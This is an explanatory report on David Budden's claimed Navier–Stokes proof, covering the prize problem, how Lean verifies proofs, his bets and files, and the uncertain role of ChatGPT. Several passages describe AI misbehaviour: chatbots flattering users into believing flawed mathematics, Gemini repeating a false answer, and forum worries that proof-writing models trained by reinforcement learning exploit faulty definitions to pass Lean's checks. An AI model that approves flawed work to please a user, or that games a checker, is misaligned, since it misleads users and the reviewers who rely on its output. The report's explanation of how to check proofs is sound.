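# How ChatGPT and other chatbots were used in David Budden's claimed Navier–Stokes proof

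## What would a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem have to show?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Engineers use them every day, and their predictions match experiments well, but for most of their history nobody could prove whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them stays smooth forever. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. In December 2025 David Budden, a former engineering director at Google DeepMind who runs an AI start-up, announced that he could prove the answer. He posted material that a commentator says he made with ChatGPT, some of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Judging his claim requires some knowledge of what a prize-winning proof must show and what a Lean check establishes.

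News reports often speak of "solving" the equations, which Cook, in *Navier-Stokes in the news*, regards as misleading. The task is to prove something about solutions that nobody can write down. It doesn't require a formula for them, or approximate numerical solutions, which computers have produced for decades.

### The equations and the four alternatives

For an incompressible fluid, meaning one that keeps its volume as it moves, the equations are:

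∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

The unknowns at each point in space and moment in time are the velocity u, which is an arrow, and the pressure p, which is a number. The viscosity ν is a positive constant that measures the fluid's internal friction (honey has more than water). The external force f, such as gravity, is given.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which has two parts. ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point, and (u · ∇)u is the change from the fluid carrying its own velocity along. The right side is the sum of the forces. Friction, ν∆u, evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels, −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low, and f is any external force. The second equation is the incompressibility condition, which requires that as much fluid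 enters any small region as leaves it. Most of the difficulty comes from (u · ∇)u, because the unknown velocity multiplies itself in that term. Doubling the velocity everywhere quadruples this term but only doubles the friction term.

A function is smooth if it can be differentiated any number of times, which rules out jumps, corners and infinite values. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description of the prize problem, starts from a smooth initial velocity that satisfies the second equation and fades at large distances faster than any power of the distance. Any external force must also be smooth and fade in the same way over both space and time. Fefferman accepts a solution as physically reasonable only if velocity and pressure are smooth everywhere and at all later times, and the total kinetic energy stays below some fixed bound.

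Breakdown means that, for some permitted starting flow, no smooth solution exists for all time. A smooth solution always exists for a short time. The longest it can last is called the "blowup time", and if it is finite, the velocity grows without limit as the blowup time approaches.

Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

- A: on all of three-dimensional space, with no external force, every permitted initial velocity has a smooth solution for all time.
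- B: the same is true in a periodic box, where the flow repeats itself at regular intervals in each direction, so that there are no far-off regions to worry about.
- C: on all of space, there is some permitted initial velocity and some smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.
- D: there is a breakdown of this kind in the periodic box.

A proof of A or B has to cover every permitted starting flow. A proof of C or D needs only one example, but it must show that no acceptable solution exists for that example.

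At least one of A and C must be true, and both could be. If A is false, some flow with no force on it breaks down, and since zero counts as a permitted force, that flow also proves C. But even if fluids with no force on them always stay smooth, a carefully chosen force might still make some fluid break down. A proof of C that uses a nonzero force would therefore answer the prize question but leave A undecided. The same goes for B and D. Tao's *Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier-Stokes Global Regularity Problem* (2011) also links the periodic box to open space, showing that a strong enough existence theorem for the box with a force would imply both A and B.

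All four statements were open when Budden made his announcement. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported a proof of breakdown by OpenAI's system. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) records that in November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, proved breakdown in the case without a force and produced a Lean version of the proof.

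### Why the problem is hard

Mathematicians had partial answers long before 2025. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved the two-dimensional versions of A and B decades ago. In three dimensions, smooth solutions last forever if the initial velocity is small enough. For large initial velocities and long times, the obvious tool is energy. With no external force, any sufficiently regular solution obeys this law:

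½ ∫ |u(x, T)|² dx + ν ∫₀ᵀ ∫ |∇u|² dx dt = ½ ∫ |u(x, 0)|² dx

The first term is the kinetic energy at time T, the second is the energy lost to friction by then, and the two add up to the energy at the start. Kinetic energy can therefore never exceed its initial value. But it is a total over all of space, so it can be modest even if the fluid moves at enormous speeds in a tiny region. Vlad Vicol, a mathematician interviewed for Nautilus' *What Makes the Hardest Equations in Physics So Difficult?*, said that at smaller scales "the kinetic energy becomes less and less useful for controlling the solution".

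If u(x, t) solves the equations without a force, so does 2u(2x, 4t), which is the same flow at half the size and twice the speed, evolving four times as fast. Energy is proportional to speed squared times volume. The speed squared is four times as large and the volume is an eighth as large, so the smaller copy has half the energy of the original. Suppose a flow passes its motion down from each size to the next, halving in size and doubling in speed at every step. Each step takes a quarter of the time of the one before, so infinitely many steps take only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times as long as the first. The speed would become infinite in a finite time, and the energy law doesn't rule this out. Friction doesn't obviously prevent it either, because at half the size friction acts four times faster, but so does everything else. In two dimensions, the smaller copy has a quarter of the area and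 therefore the same energy as the original, so the energy bound still constrains the flow at small scales.

The energy law doesn't rule out such a cascade, but that doesn't show a real flow can produce one. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, describes a plausible mechanism in terms of vorticity, the local spin of the fluid. In two dimensions, the flow only carries spin around, and friction spreads it out. In three dimensions, the flow can also stretch a spinning tube of fluid, which makes the tube spin faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms.

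In *Finite Time Blowup for an Averaged Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equation*, Tao (2014) replaced the self-multiplying term with a carefully averaged version of it. The altered equation obeys the same energy law and the same kinds of standard estimate, but Tao constructed a smooth solution of it that blows up in finite time. This shows that no proof of A can rest on the energy law and those estimates alone, since the same argument would wrongly prove that the altered equation stays smooth. Tao remarked that people still occasionally try this approach. An examiner who receives a supposed proof of smoothness can usefully ask early on where the argument uses a feature of the true equations that the averaged ones lack. This question does not help in checking a supposed proof of breakdown.

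Simulation alone can't settle the matter. In 1993 Robert Kerr simulated a pair of vortex tubes spinning in opposite directions and saw signs of blowup, but these disappeared when Thomas Hou and Ruo Li later ran the same scenario at much higher resolution, according to the Gómez-Serrano notes. A computer can contribute to a proof if the author first computes an approximate solution and then proves, with strict bounds on every rounding error, that an exact solution lies close to it.

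### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which for a long argument can take months. Lean offers another way. An author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, often building on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that other people have already proved in Lean. Such a translation is a formalisation. Here is a very small one:

```lean
theorem toy (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) :
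    b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers a and b, and assumes that they are equal, labelling that assumption h. The second line gives the conclusion, b = a. The third is the proof, which reverses h. Lean expands this into a complete chain of logical steps and passes it to the kernel, a comparatively small program that checks each step against fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. Because everything else in Lean has to go through the kernel, trusting the result requires trusting far less code than the whole system contains.

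If the third line were just "exact h", Lean would report an error, because h is a proof of a = b and the goal is b = a. A file compiles when it passes Lean's checks without errors. A finished proof must compile, but a file can compile without proving the main claim.

The most obvious way to leave a gap in a Lean proof is to use the keyword "sorry". If it replaces the third line, Lean prints a warning but still accepts the theorem and lets later theorems build on it. Authors routinely use it as a placeholder while they work, but the gap can be far from the result that people look at. According to the Lean reference manual, the editor still shows tick marks beside a theorem when something it depends on contains a "sorry". The command "#print axioms" exposes these gaps by listing everything a theorem assumes, whether directly or through earlier results.

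An axiom is a statement that the author declares to be true without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, which are harmless. Anyone can add more, and Lean cannot check that the additions are true or even consistent with one another. The Lean manual's chapter *Axioms* has a two-line file that assumes a falsehood and derives 2 = 5 from it. In the same way, an author could declare the hardest step of a proof as an axiom, deduce a famous theorem from it in a few lines, and have a file that compiles without a warning. The command "#print axioms" also lists this kind of assumption.

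The command does not expose an assumption that an author places inside the theorem's own statement, where h sits in the toy example, so somebody has to read the statement to catch it. An exchange between Pechersky and Rute (2022) on the Lean users' forum includes a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4. The proof is valid, and the command lists no axioms, because the theorem claims only that 3 = 4 *if* 1 = 2.

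Reading the statement also matters because the kernel can confirm that a formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A reader can check the toy theorem at a glance, but a formal version of alternative A has to spell out what a velocity field is, how to differentiate it, what counts as smooth, how fast the initial flow must fade and what bounded energy means. One wrong definition can make the statement false or much easier to prove than the original problem. Such an error is called a misformalisation, and people have made it with the Navier–Stokes problem.

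Lean's developers recommend different amounts of checking depending on who wrote the proof. For honest work that may contain mistakes, the tick marks and the list of axioms provide considerable assurance. In the manual, the developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommend checking both with a tool named comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a short file containing the exact statement without a proof. The tool then tests whether the submitted file proves that statement, with the same definitions and only the permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also checks the result with several independently written kernels. A person still has to confirm that the first file states the intended theorem.

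A chatbot such as ChatGPT can write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose or in Lean code, but the kernel can check only the code. A competent reader has to check a prose proof, as they would a human's, and the quality of the writing doesn't show whether the steps hold. For example, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) describes earlier work by Alpöge and Buckmaster on simpler fluid equations, which they had formalised in Lean while their AI-assisted prose was still, in their own words, "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics".

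## What did Budden announce, wager and release?

Budden made his claim on X, where most of the argument about it took place. The fullest account elsewhere is a thread on the Lean users' forum. Freeman (2026) started it on 2 January 2026, under the title *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, by asking where to find the forum's discussion of the proof. There was no such discussion, and Eric Wieser, a longtime contributor to Mathlib, replied that the forum had nothing to discuss without the promised Lean file. Other members still spent the next few days describing Budden's files, quoting him and arguing over his bets. Budden did not post in the thread, so his side of the story comes mostly through people who doubted him.

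### Budden's background and the DeepMind connection

Learning Library's *Preventing LLM-Induced Psychosis at Work*, a machine transcript of a video about the case, says Budden was formerly director of engineering at DeepMind and calls his start-up "Pingu". The start-up's name is doubtful because the transcript also misspells Budden as "Buden", "Button" and "Bud", and the forum members who mention the start-up don't name it.

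His earlier career is easier to trace if three short records all describe the same man. *David Budden*, a profile in the Australian publication Business News, lists a doctorate in computer vision and artificial intelligence, a world title in robot football in 2014 and postdoctoral work at MIT. On the bibliography site csauthors.net, the entry *David M. Budden* lists at least 25 papers from 2012 to 2018 and affiliations with the University of Newcastle in Australia, the University of Melbourne and MIT. A separate entry, *David Budden*, lists at least 26 papers from 2018 to 2024, including reports on two of Google's language models, Gopher and RecurrentGemma. The profile doesn't mention DeepMind and the bibliography splits the career in two, but the matching name, field and dates make it very likely that these are the same person. The recent papers' titles are about language models, graphs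 and teaching neural networks to carry out algorithms, not the mathematical analysis of fluids.

Tomas Skrivan, a Lean user, in effect asked the forum why anyone was listening to Budden, who sounded to him like anyone else who had lazily handed an unsolved problem to a chatbot. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, answered that people knew DeepMind was thinking about Navier–Stokes, so Budden's past there gave the claim "some extra credence" at the beginning.

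DeepMind's interest was public. *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, cites two press articles from 2025. In January DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, reportedly expected a solution within a year to eighteen months. In June, according to the question's author, El País described a solution by a DeepMind team and Javier Gómez-Serrano as "imminent". In September DeepMind announced a paper on unstable singularities, which are breakdowns that the slightest change to the starting flow would prevent. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) called the work significant progress towards answering the prize question.

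Budden was not an author of that paper, as Wieser pointed out. A member of the team might have had unpublished results to build on, which would have given outsiders some reason to withhold judgment. They had much less reason to do so for a former engineering director with no visible part in the project. Buzzard said that the early credence disappeared within a few hours, and that he considered the matter settled on the first day, when Budden offered Lean code that didn't compile to show that his work was promising.

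### The announcement

The exact wording and day of Budden's first announcement are unclear. According to Learning Library, he bet publicly that he could solve the problem, then published some equations and "what he called a lean proof" over the weekend of 20 December 2025, with a full proof to follow. The claim can't be much later than that, because a Manifold question about its outcome, *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* (2025), already existed on 21 December, when its creator added a rule for the case in which Budden released several versions.

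The promised date of the full proof is unclear. The transcript gives it as "December first", almost three weeks before the weekend in question. "December 31st" would make sense, since transcription software could easily drop the "thirty" and one of Budden's bets ran to the end of the year. Jason Rute, a researcher on AI and theorem proving, also recalled Budden talking about writing all the code at the last minute, which suggests the deadline was close. But this is a reconstruction that no quotation from Budden confirms.

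It is also unclear what he thought he could prove. His surviving statements don't specify which of the four alternatives in Fefferman's official description he meant. Freeman understood him to have a Lean proof that the equation "is well behaved", which would mean smoothness, but Freeman was a newcomer looking for information about the claim and had not seen the proof. The bets refer to the problem by its usual name, without specifying whether he would prove smoothness or its breakdown.

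Budden's choice of formal statement also doesn't show whether he was claiming to prove existence or breakdown. According to Skrivan, Budden said he was using the one in LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems, a public collection of Lean versions of the prize problems. Its central statement on Navier–Stokes joined existence and breakdown with an "or", so a proof of either would have satisfied it. Forum members soon found that the statement was also faulty.

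Examiners needed to know whether Budden claimed to prove smoothness or breakdown, because the two proofs must meet different requirements. Without a stated theorem, nobody could tell which requirements applied.

### The bets

The Manifold question names Marcus Hutter and Isaac King as Budden's opponents in the wager. Hutter is an AI theorist best known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal decision-maker. Learning Library puts the stake at $10,000. Wieser suggested on the forum that someone might obtain "a $10k reward" and "at least a $1k charity donation" by engaging with Budden at the right time. Neither source matches the sums to the opponents or gives the odds.

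Timothy Chow, a mathematician on the forum, quoted the central clause of the $10,000 bet. Budden bet that he would "upload a paper to arXiv.org during the calendar year 2025" that provided a solution to the problem. Mathematicians normally post papers on arXiv, a public server, before a journal has reviewed them. Mirek Olšák, another member, listed a further condition, that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognise the paper as a solution. On this account, Budden would lose if he had uploaded nothing by the end of 31 December, and even if he uploaded a paper in time, he could not win until the institute recognised it.

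The clause requires a paper but no Lean code, so even a flawless Lean file could not have won the bet without a paper. Budden's promise of a Lean proof was therefore a separate commitment, which people could test much faster than a long prose argument.

The word "upload" caused a small legal dispute. The arXiv's moderators screen submissions, and Chow's own papers had waited there for weeks. He had also heard of moderators rejecting reasonable papers. Chow saw no difficulty if Budden started his upload in 2025 and the paper appeared in 2026, but that left open what would happen if the moderators rejected it.

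Olšák thought Budden could still win in principle if he submitted a solution, the arXiv rejected it, and he then published it elsewhere and gained the institute's recognition. Chow objected that the word in the bet is "upload", not "submit", and that one could reasonably say a paper that never appears on the arXiv was never uploaded to it. Olšák's reading seems closer to the purpose of the bet, which was surely about whether Budden had a solution, not how moderators treat unfamiliar authors. Chow's reading is at least as close to the ordinary meaning of "upload".

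If Budden sent nothing to the arXiv by midnight on 31 December, he lost under either reading. A submission still held by moderators would have left room for argument, but nobody reported one. On 3 January Buzzard tried to end the discussion by calling it a debate about "a non-existing arxiv paper". Nobody in the thread contradicted him, and no such paper has come to light since. There appears to be no public record of whether Budden paid Hutter, King or a charity.

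On 2 January, Chow also suggested that someone offer Budden a much larger bet, of $1 million, that he was wrong. Lean would be the arbiter, and an independent third party would settle the bet. Chow granted that the ethics might be questionable. The next day he proposed the Clay Mathematics Institute as the third party and argued that the money could pay for better standards for checking Lean proofs. The thread contains no sign that Budden received such an offer.

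### The files

On 3 January Rute listed the Lean material that Budden had produced: two files posted on separate occasions, at least one screenshot, and a third file sent privately to Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at the research group Epoch AI. Others knew of the private file because Budden had mentioned it on X.

The first code appeared around 20 December and did not compile. Rute described the early files as circular, with many axioms and assumptions. One public file was named ns-lite.lean. By 24 December, Glazer had written on the Manifold page that everyone agreed it was invalid. It isn't certain whether this was the first or second file.

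Glazer then coached Budden, for example by encouraging him to make his code run in Lean's web editor so that others could check it without installing anything. Rute thought that Budden had learned to use Lean correctly as a result, and he counted one file that passed Lean's checks. It isn't clear whether that was the second public file or the private one. Olšák, who also knew of a file that compiled, added that Budden himself described its contents as just some basic results. Budden therefore did not present his only working file as a proof of the prize problem.

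The last item in Rute's inventory was Budden's screenshot of the many errors he was still trying to fix. Rute concluded that Budden had never had anything resembling a working Lean proof, and that his public claims were "ambitious promises to deliver". He inferred this partly from Budden's talk of writing the code at the last minute and partly from how simple the released code was. His conclusion concerns only the Lean work, and Budden might have had a longer, unreleased argument in prose. But Budden had chosen to offer Lean code as evidence, and after two weeks the code covered only preliminary results.

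Budden's last known statement is a post that Wieser quoted on the forum on 5 January, in which Budden swore at Lean. Budden wrote that he still meant to finish, but "I'm fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs". Rute explained that one of Budden's main complaints was that code that worked on his own computer failed in the web editor, even though both used some release of Lean 4. Wieser judged from the errors that the two releases were different and that a change to Mathlib more than one release earlier had caused some of the trouble.

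Such breakages don't explain the absence of a proof, because Budden could have published a complete file that worked on his own machine and listed the versions it needed. Rute said that Budden never explained how he had installed Lean or which version he was running, and that posting a whole project instead of single files would have helped a lot. The breakages are still a nuisance to honest users, and Olšák conceded that Lean is far less convenient than computer algebra for work on differential equations.

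### How traders expected the claim to end

The Manifold question asked how the claim would end, with a deadline at the end of January 2026. A copy from 24 December 2025 has these prices:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| No proof released, or the code doesn't compile | 35% |
| Incomplete proof, for example with "sorry" or an added axiom | 31% |
| Wrong problem or misformalisation | 24% |
| Mathematical error or other issue | 6% |
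| A bug in Lean itself | 3% |
| Validated as correct | 2% |

Apparently only 18 people had traded, with play money, and nobody earns much by pushing a price from 2% down to zero, so the figures are a poor guide to the exact chance of success. They do show that within days of the first file the traders were arguing almost entirely about how the proof would fail. For comparison, on 16 December the traders on the other Manifold question gave a 22% chance that Gómez-Serrano and DeepMind would publish a solution by 2027.

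Much of the discussion under the question was about files with several faults. The creator first ruled that a wrong problem statement would take precedence over an incomplete proof, because someone who formalises the wrong problem hasn't attempted the real one. Glazer replied that a computer can find an added axiom automatically, while checking a statement takes people a lot of work, so scrutiny would probably stop as soon as anyone found an axiom. He cited ns-lite.lean, where, as far as he could tell, nobody had bothered to determine whether the statement was correct. The creator then agreed to record the fault as an incomplete proof if a file used axioms and nobody had verified its statement.

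The question's final outcome is unknown. Most of what Rute listed was partial snippets or code that fails to compile, which counts as no proof under the rules. The one file that passed Lean's checks might have supported a verdict of "incomplete", depending on how generously the creator treated a set of basic results. The rules would have extended the deadline if a serious review was under way at the end of January, but there is no sign of one.

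Buzzard wrote on 2 January that a journalist had contacted him that day about "this farce". Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that he ignored journalists' requests and refused to discuss the matter on X, hoping it would go away. Another forum member, Artie Khovanov, suggested briefing reporters bluntly but off the record. No press report on the claim has surfaced, perhaps partly because specialists were reluctant to comment. The forum thread turned to a proposed feature for Lean's editor and ended on 12 January with nothing further from Budden. No later statement by him about the proof has surfaced.

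## What did ChatGPT and other chatbots do in the work?

People discussed Budden's use of chatbots with far more confidence than the evidence supports. The evidence is mainly a video commentator's description of Budden's equations and prompts, a Lean user's guess about his first file, and one sentence from Budden himself. The commentator says Budden shared some of his prompts at the time, but no known account quotes them or the model's replies.

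In a project like this, a chatbot can suggest the central idea, write out the mathematics, check it, translate it into Lean, or repair the translation when Lean rejects it. Evidence that Budden used ChatGPT for one of these tasks does little to show whether he used it for the others.

### The commentator

The claim that Budden used ChatGPT comes from the video that Learning Library transcribed. The speaker is almost certainly Nate B. Jones, who hosts a daily programme about AI strategy. *If This Can Happen to an Ex-DeepMind Leader* (Jones, 2026) describes an episode that uses Budden as its example and makes the same points as the transcript, including an unusual prediction that businesses will start testing their leaders for undue AI influence. The speaker calls 2026 "next year", so he must have recorded the video within days of Budden's first release.

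Jones says he is not a mathematician and did not examine the proof himself. That hardly affects his account of the prompts Budden posted, since reading them takes no mathematical training. But Jones introduces the prompts by describing what "people noticed" in them, so he may not have read them himself either.

### Finding the idea and writing the mathematics

The transcript garbles Jones's key phrase as "chat GPT 5.2 to prodriven equations". He probably said "ChatGPT 5.2 Pro-driven equations". Pro is a version of the model that spends longer on each answer. Jones doesn't explain how he knew which model was used, but nobody can tell a model's version from an equation, so Budden had probably named it in a post or shown it in a screenshot.

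"Driven" could describe very different uses of ChatGPT. Budden might have asked it for a strategy and followed it, or he might have had a strategy and asked the model to carry out the calculations. He might also have done the calculations himself and asked it to write them up neatly. The published equations could look the same in all three cases, but the central idea would be ChatGPT's in the first and Budden's in the last.

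There are weak reasons to suspect that the model did a good deal of the work. Budden's published research is in machine learning, so he would have needed more help with the analysis of fluids than a specialist. Jones also doubts that Budden was solving the problem "in 3 or 4 days", which would be very little time to develop such an argument unaided. But Jones doesn't say where he got that figure, and someone who had thought about a problem for months could still write it up in a few days. Tomas Skrivan's remark about lazily asking a chatbot is not evidence of this, since he began the same message by asking who Budden was.

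A full chat log would show where David Budden's approach came from, because a reader could find the message where each idea first appears and see whether he or the model wrote it. Such a log exists for Allan Brooks, who became convinced with ChatGPT's help that he had an untapped genius for mathematics. According to FlowingData's *Man convinced of genius by chatbot*, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman evaluated his very long conversation for the New York Times. Little is known about Budden's approach itself, and its origin is unknown because there is no known log of this kind for him.

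### Checking the mathematics

Jones reports that Budden shared prompts in which he asked the AI to check his work, but in a "confirmatory" way, meaning that the wording invited agreement. This is the most specific claim anyone has made about how Budden used a chatbot, and if he posted the prompts himself, it is based on his own material. But Jones doesn't quote any of the prompts, and it is unclear how many there were, what mathematics Budden included, what the model replied, and whether he also wrote tougher prompts that he didn't share.

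Without the wording of Budden's real prompts, this report uses two invented ones to illustrate the distinction. Both concern the same false lemma (a smaller result that a longer proof relies on).

An invented confirmatory prompt:

> I've finished my proof that smooth solutions exist for all time. The key is Lemma 4: a flow whose total kinetic energy is at most E can never move faster than some top speed that depends only on E. Since energy never increases, the speed can't blow up. Please check that this is rigorous and confirm that it's ready to post.

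An invented adversarial prompt:

> A supposed proof relies on the lemma that a flow whose total kinetic energy is at most E can never exceed some speed that depends only on E. Assume the lemma is false and look for a counterexample, with numbers I can check by hand. If you can't find one, name the first step in the attached argument that doesn't follow from the earlier ones.

The lemma would rule out breakdown if it were true, but it is false. Suppose any permitted starting flow is shrunk to a hundredth of its size in every direction and made a thousand times faster. Its volume falls by a factor of a million and its speed squared rises by the same factor, so its total energy stays the same. Repeating this makes the flow another thousand times faster with the same energy, so the energy alone can't set a limit on the speed.

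In the confirmatory prompt, the user presents the proof as finished, reveals which answer they hope for, and asks for one verdict on the whole argument. A language model produces text that fits what came before, and approval fits this request very well. Even a reply that mentions the gap can make it easy to miss among compliments and present it as a detail to tidy up before posting.

The adversarial prompt doesn't reveal whose proof it is. It isolates one claim and asks for something the user can test without trusting the model. If the reply contains the shrunken flow, the user can confirm that the lemma fails using only multiplication. Being able to check the reply matters more than the prompt's suspicious tone. Adding "be brutally honest" to the confirmatory prompt might produce a harsher reply, but it would still be an opinion that only an expert could assess.

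Jones advises people to regularly ask their chatbot to be adversarial. This is sensible, but it doesn't make the chatbot a reliable referee. A model told to find an error may invent one, or miss a real one that is too hard for it to spot.

A chatbot's reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest prompt. Brooks eventually took his theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which identified it as a delusion. An excerpt on Longreads attributes this to Gemini having received the whole fantastical scenario in the first message. ChatGPT had received it piece by piece over many prompts. If that explanation is right, an adversarial prompt at the end of a long and friendly conversation might work less well than a neutral one in a new conversation. A reader would therefore need the messages before Budden's prompts to judge them properly.

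Starting a new conversation doesn't always help, though. Freeman, who opened the Lean forum's thread about Budden, had asked Gemini where to find the discussion of Budden's proof. Gemini's answer, that it was somewhere on the forum, was false. Freeman wrote that a chatbot usually makes up something different when he asks again in a new conversation, but this time he kept getting the same wrong answer.

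### Translating it into Lean

The claim that a chatbot translated the proof into Lean is based on a guess by Mirek Olšák in Freeman's thread. Budden's first published file had so many errors that Olšák suspected nobody had tried to run Lean on it. He imagined that someone had asked ChatGPT or Gemini to "Translate this math document into Lean", but he didn't know which of them, if either, Budden had used.

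The guess makes sense given how people usually write Lean. The editor marks errors as the author types, so someone writing a proof by hand tends to find them one at a time. A chatbot without access to Lean can produce hundreds of lines at once. The code may have the right keywords and plausible lemma names but still fail almost everywhere.

Budden probably posted the first file without running it, if a report of one of its errors is accurate. The file allegedly used a command called native_decide, which settles a statement by running a program, to prove that e⁻² is less than 0.14. The inequality is true, but Olšák pointed out that the command can't prove it unless someone first rebuilds the way Lean handles real numbers. Other errors might have appeared only on other people's computers, as Budden later said of other code, but this line would have failed on his too. The error supports Olšák's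 suspicion that nobody had tested the code, but it doesn't show that a chatbot wrote it, since an impatient beginner can also post untested code.

Learning Library's written summary of the video calls the Lean proof "ChatGPT-generated", but Jones doesn't quite say this in the transcript. He connects ChatGPT with the equations and then mentions "what he called a lean proof" as a further item. The summary appears to have merged the two. The people who criticised ns-lite.lean in the comments under *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* didn't discuss who or what had written it.

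AI may also have helped write the formal statement that Budden was trying to prove. He said he took it from a collection called LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems, which Skrivan remembered as mostly AI-generated. Olšák wondered whether a language model had caused one of the collection's mistakes. If AI was used to write the statement, that happened before Budden adopted it, and he had no part in the decision. Jason Rute described Elliot Glazer, who was coaching Budden, as one of the people pushing for the collection's use. Glazer replied that he had said on X that it hadn't had enough scrutiny.

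Skrivan feared that if an AI then tried to prove a faulty statement, Budden would post a long, complicated file that compiled but contained a trick somewhere in the middle that exploited a bad definition. Developers often train models to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model whenever its proof passes Lean's checks. Such a trick earns the same reward as real mathematics and may be much easier to find. Eric Vergo, another forum member, thought this behaviour was exactly what one should expect from how these models learn. Rute was less worried in Budden's case because he saw no sign of a working proof, with or without tricks.

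### Repairing the Lean errors

Budden was evidently running Lean by the time he posted his screenshot of error messages. Someone using a chatbot to fix Lean code typically copies the error messages into the chat, pastes the revised code back into the editor and runs Lean again, often many times. A coding agent, which is a model with permission to run programs, can repeat these steps without help. Budden never explained how he was using Lean, so it isn't clear whether he used a chatbot, used an agent or fixed the errors by hand.

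Budden's only known comment on language models comes from this stage of the work. In a January post, he complained that his battle was "with mathlib, not with LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). The most natural reading is that he was using them, was reasonably happy with them, and blamed Mathlib for the delay. He may instead have been answering Jones and others, who had already blamed chatbots for his claim, in which case the comment is little evidence of how he worked. It would be a strange way to deny using language models at all, because he said only that they weren't his problem.

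Wieser quoted the post without the messages around it, and Budden didn't name a chatbot or say what he was using one for. The comment makes it likely that language models were still part of the project in January, probably including in the Lean work. Wieser took the outburst as a sign that Lean had made it too hard for Budden "to get away with writing nonsense".

The errors don't show whether a chatbot was involved. Wieser traced some of them to a change in WithLp, a part of Mathlib that attaches a chosen notion of length to a list of coordinates. Code about velocities in three-dimensional space can easily depend on it. Chatbots learn Lean from existing code, much of it older than the latest Mathlib, so they often write in a style that no longer works. But a person with an old copy of Mathlib, which Budden probably had, would run into the same errors. The two explanations could both be true,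 since old-style code from a chatbot would run on an old installation and then fail in the web editor.

Budden eventually produced a file that compiled, which Rute credited to Glazer's coaching. A chatbot may also have helped, but it is not possible to tell which corrections came from Glazer, Budden or a model, because there are no earlier and later versions of the file with a conversation in between.

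### Did any chatbot approve the whole proof?

No known record shows a chatbot declaring Budden's whole proof correct. The closest is Jones's remark that ChatGPT seemed to have convinced Budden that he was close to a solution. Jones was inferring what Budden believed, not reporting what ChatGPT had written, and being close to a solution is different from having one. If Jones described the confirmatory prompts fairly, they make it more likely that Budden received approving replies, but no known account quotes one. There may not have been a whole proof to approve, since Budden talked of writing all the Lean code at the last minute.

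Some people who claim to have solved the problem publish their chatbot reviews. Polihronov (2025), in *High-Expert AI Endorsement*, presents a different supposed solution and links to reviews of it by ChatGPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the page, AI "consistently found the proof original, mathematically rigorous, and correct". The reviews evidently didn't persuade mathematicians, who still regarded the problem as open at the end of 2025, but they let readers see which models approved the argument and why. Nothing comparable exists for Budden's claimed proof.

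Gemini comes up only in Olšák's guess about the first file and in Freeman's search for the forum discussion, and Budden had no part in that search. No known account of Budden's work mentions Claude or Grok, although Grok is built into X, where he was posting.

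## What did people find when they examined the Lean files?

Nobody published a full review of Budden's files, but a few Lean users opened them and left short remarks on the forum and on Manifold. Two forum members made the most striking discovery when they refuted, in one evening, both halves of the formal problem statement that Budden reportedly meant to prove. That statement was in a file Budden had not written.

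### The faults in Budden's own files

*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's short guide for people who believe they have a Lean proof, lists five requirements. The code must be in a repository, as a complete project, not a loose file. The repository must compile, and the compiled part must include the main theorem. The theorem must depend only on the standard axioms, and its statement must match its author's description of it.

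Budden posted single files instead of a repository, so he didn't meet the guide's first requirement. A repository records which versions of Lean and Mathlib the code needs, which matters because Lean has a new release every month and Mathlib changes daily. Budden's readers never learned which versions his code needed. It would be harsh to blame him for not knowing about the guide, since even Rute (2025) admitted in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that he hadn't known about it.

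The early files also failed to compile. One error doesn't always ruin a whole file, because Lean may still accept the theorems around it. But Rute's description suggests that fixing the errors wouldn't have helped much, because he found the logic circular and full of axioms and assumptions. Lean rejects a proof that simply cites the theorem it is meant to prove, so circular reasoning has to enter through an assumption. Rute didn't quote the files, but an invented example shows the pattern:

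```lean
axiom never_breaks :
  ∀ u, PermittedStart u → StaysSmooth u

theorem navier_stokes :
  ∀ u, PermittedStart u → StaysSmooth u :=
  never_breaks
```

If the author has defined the two conditions, this compiles, but it proves nothing because the axiom is the same statement as the theorem. In a longer file the assumption might be harder to recognise. For example, an author could assume a limit on the fluid's top speed and deduce smoothness from it by standard arguments, but proving that limit is the hard part.

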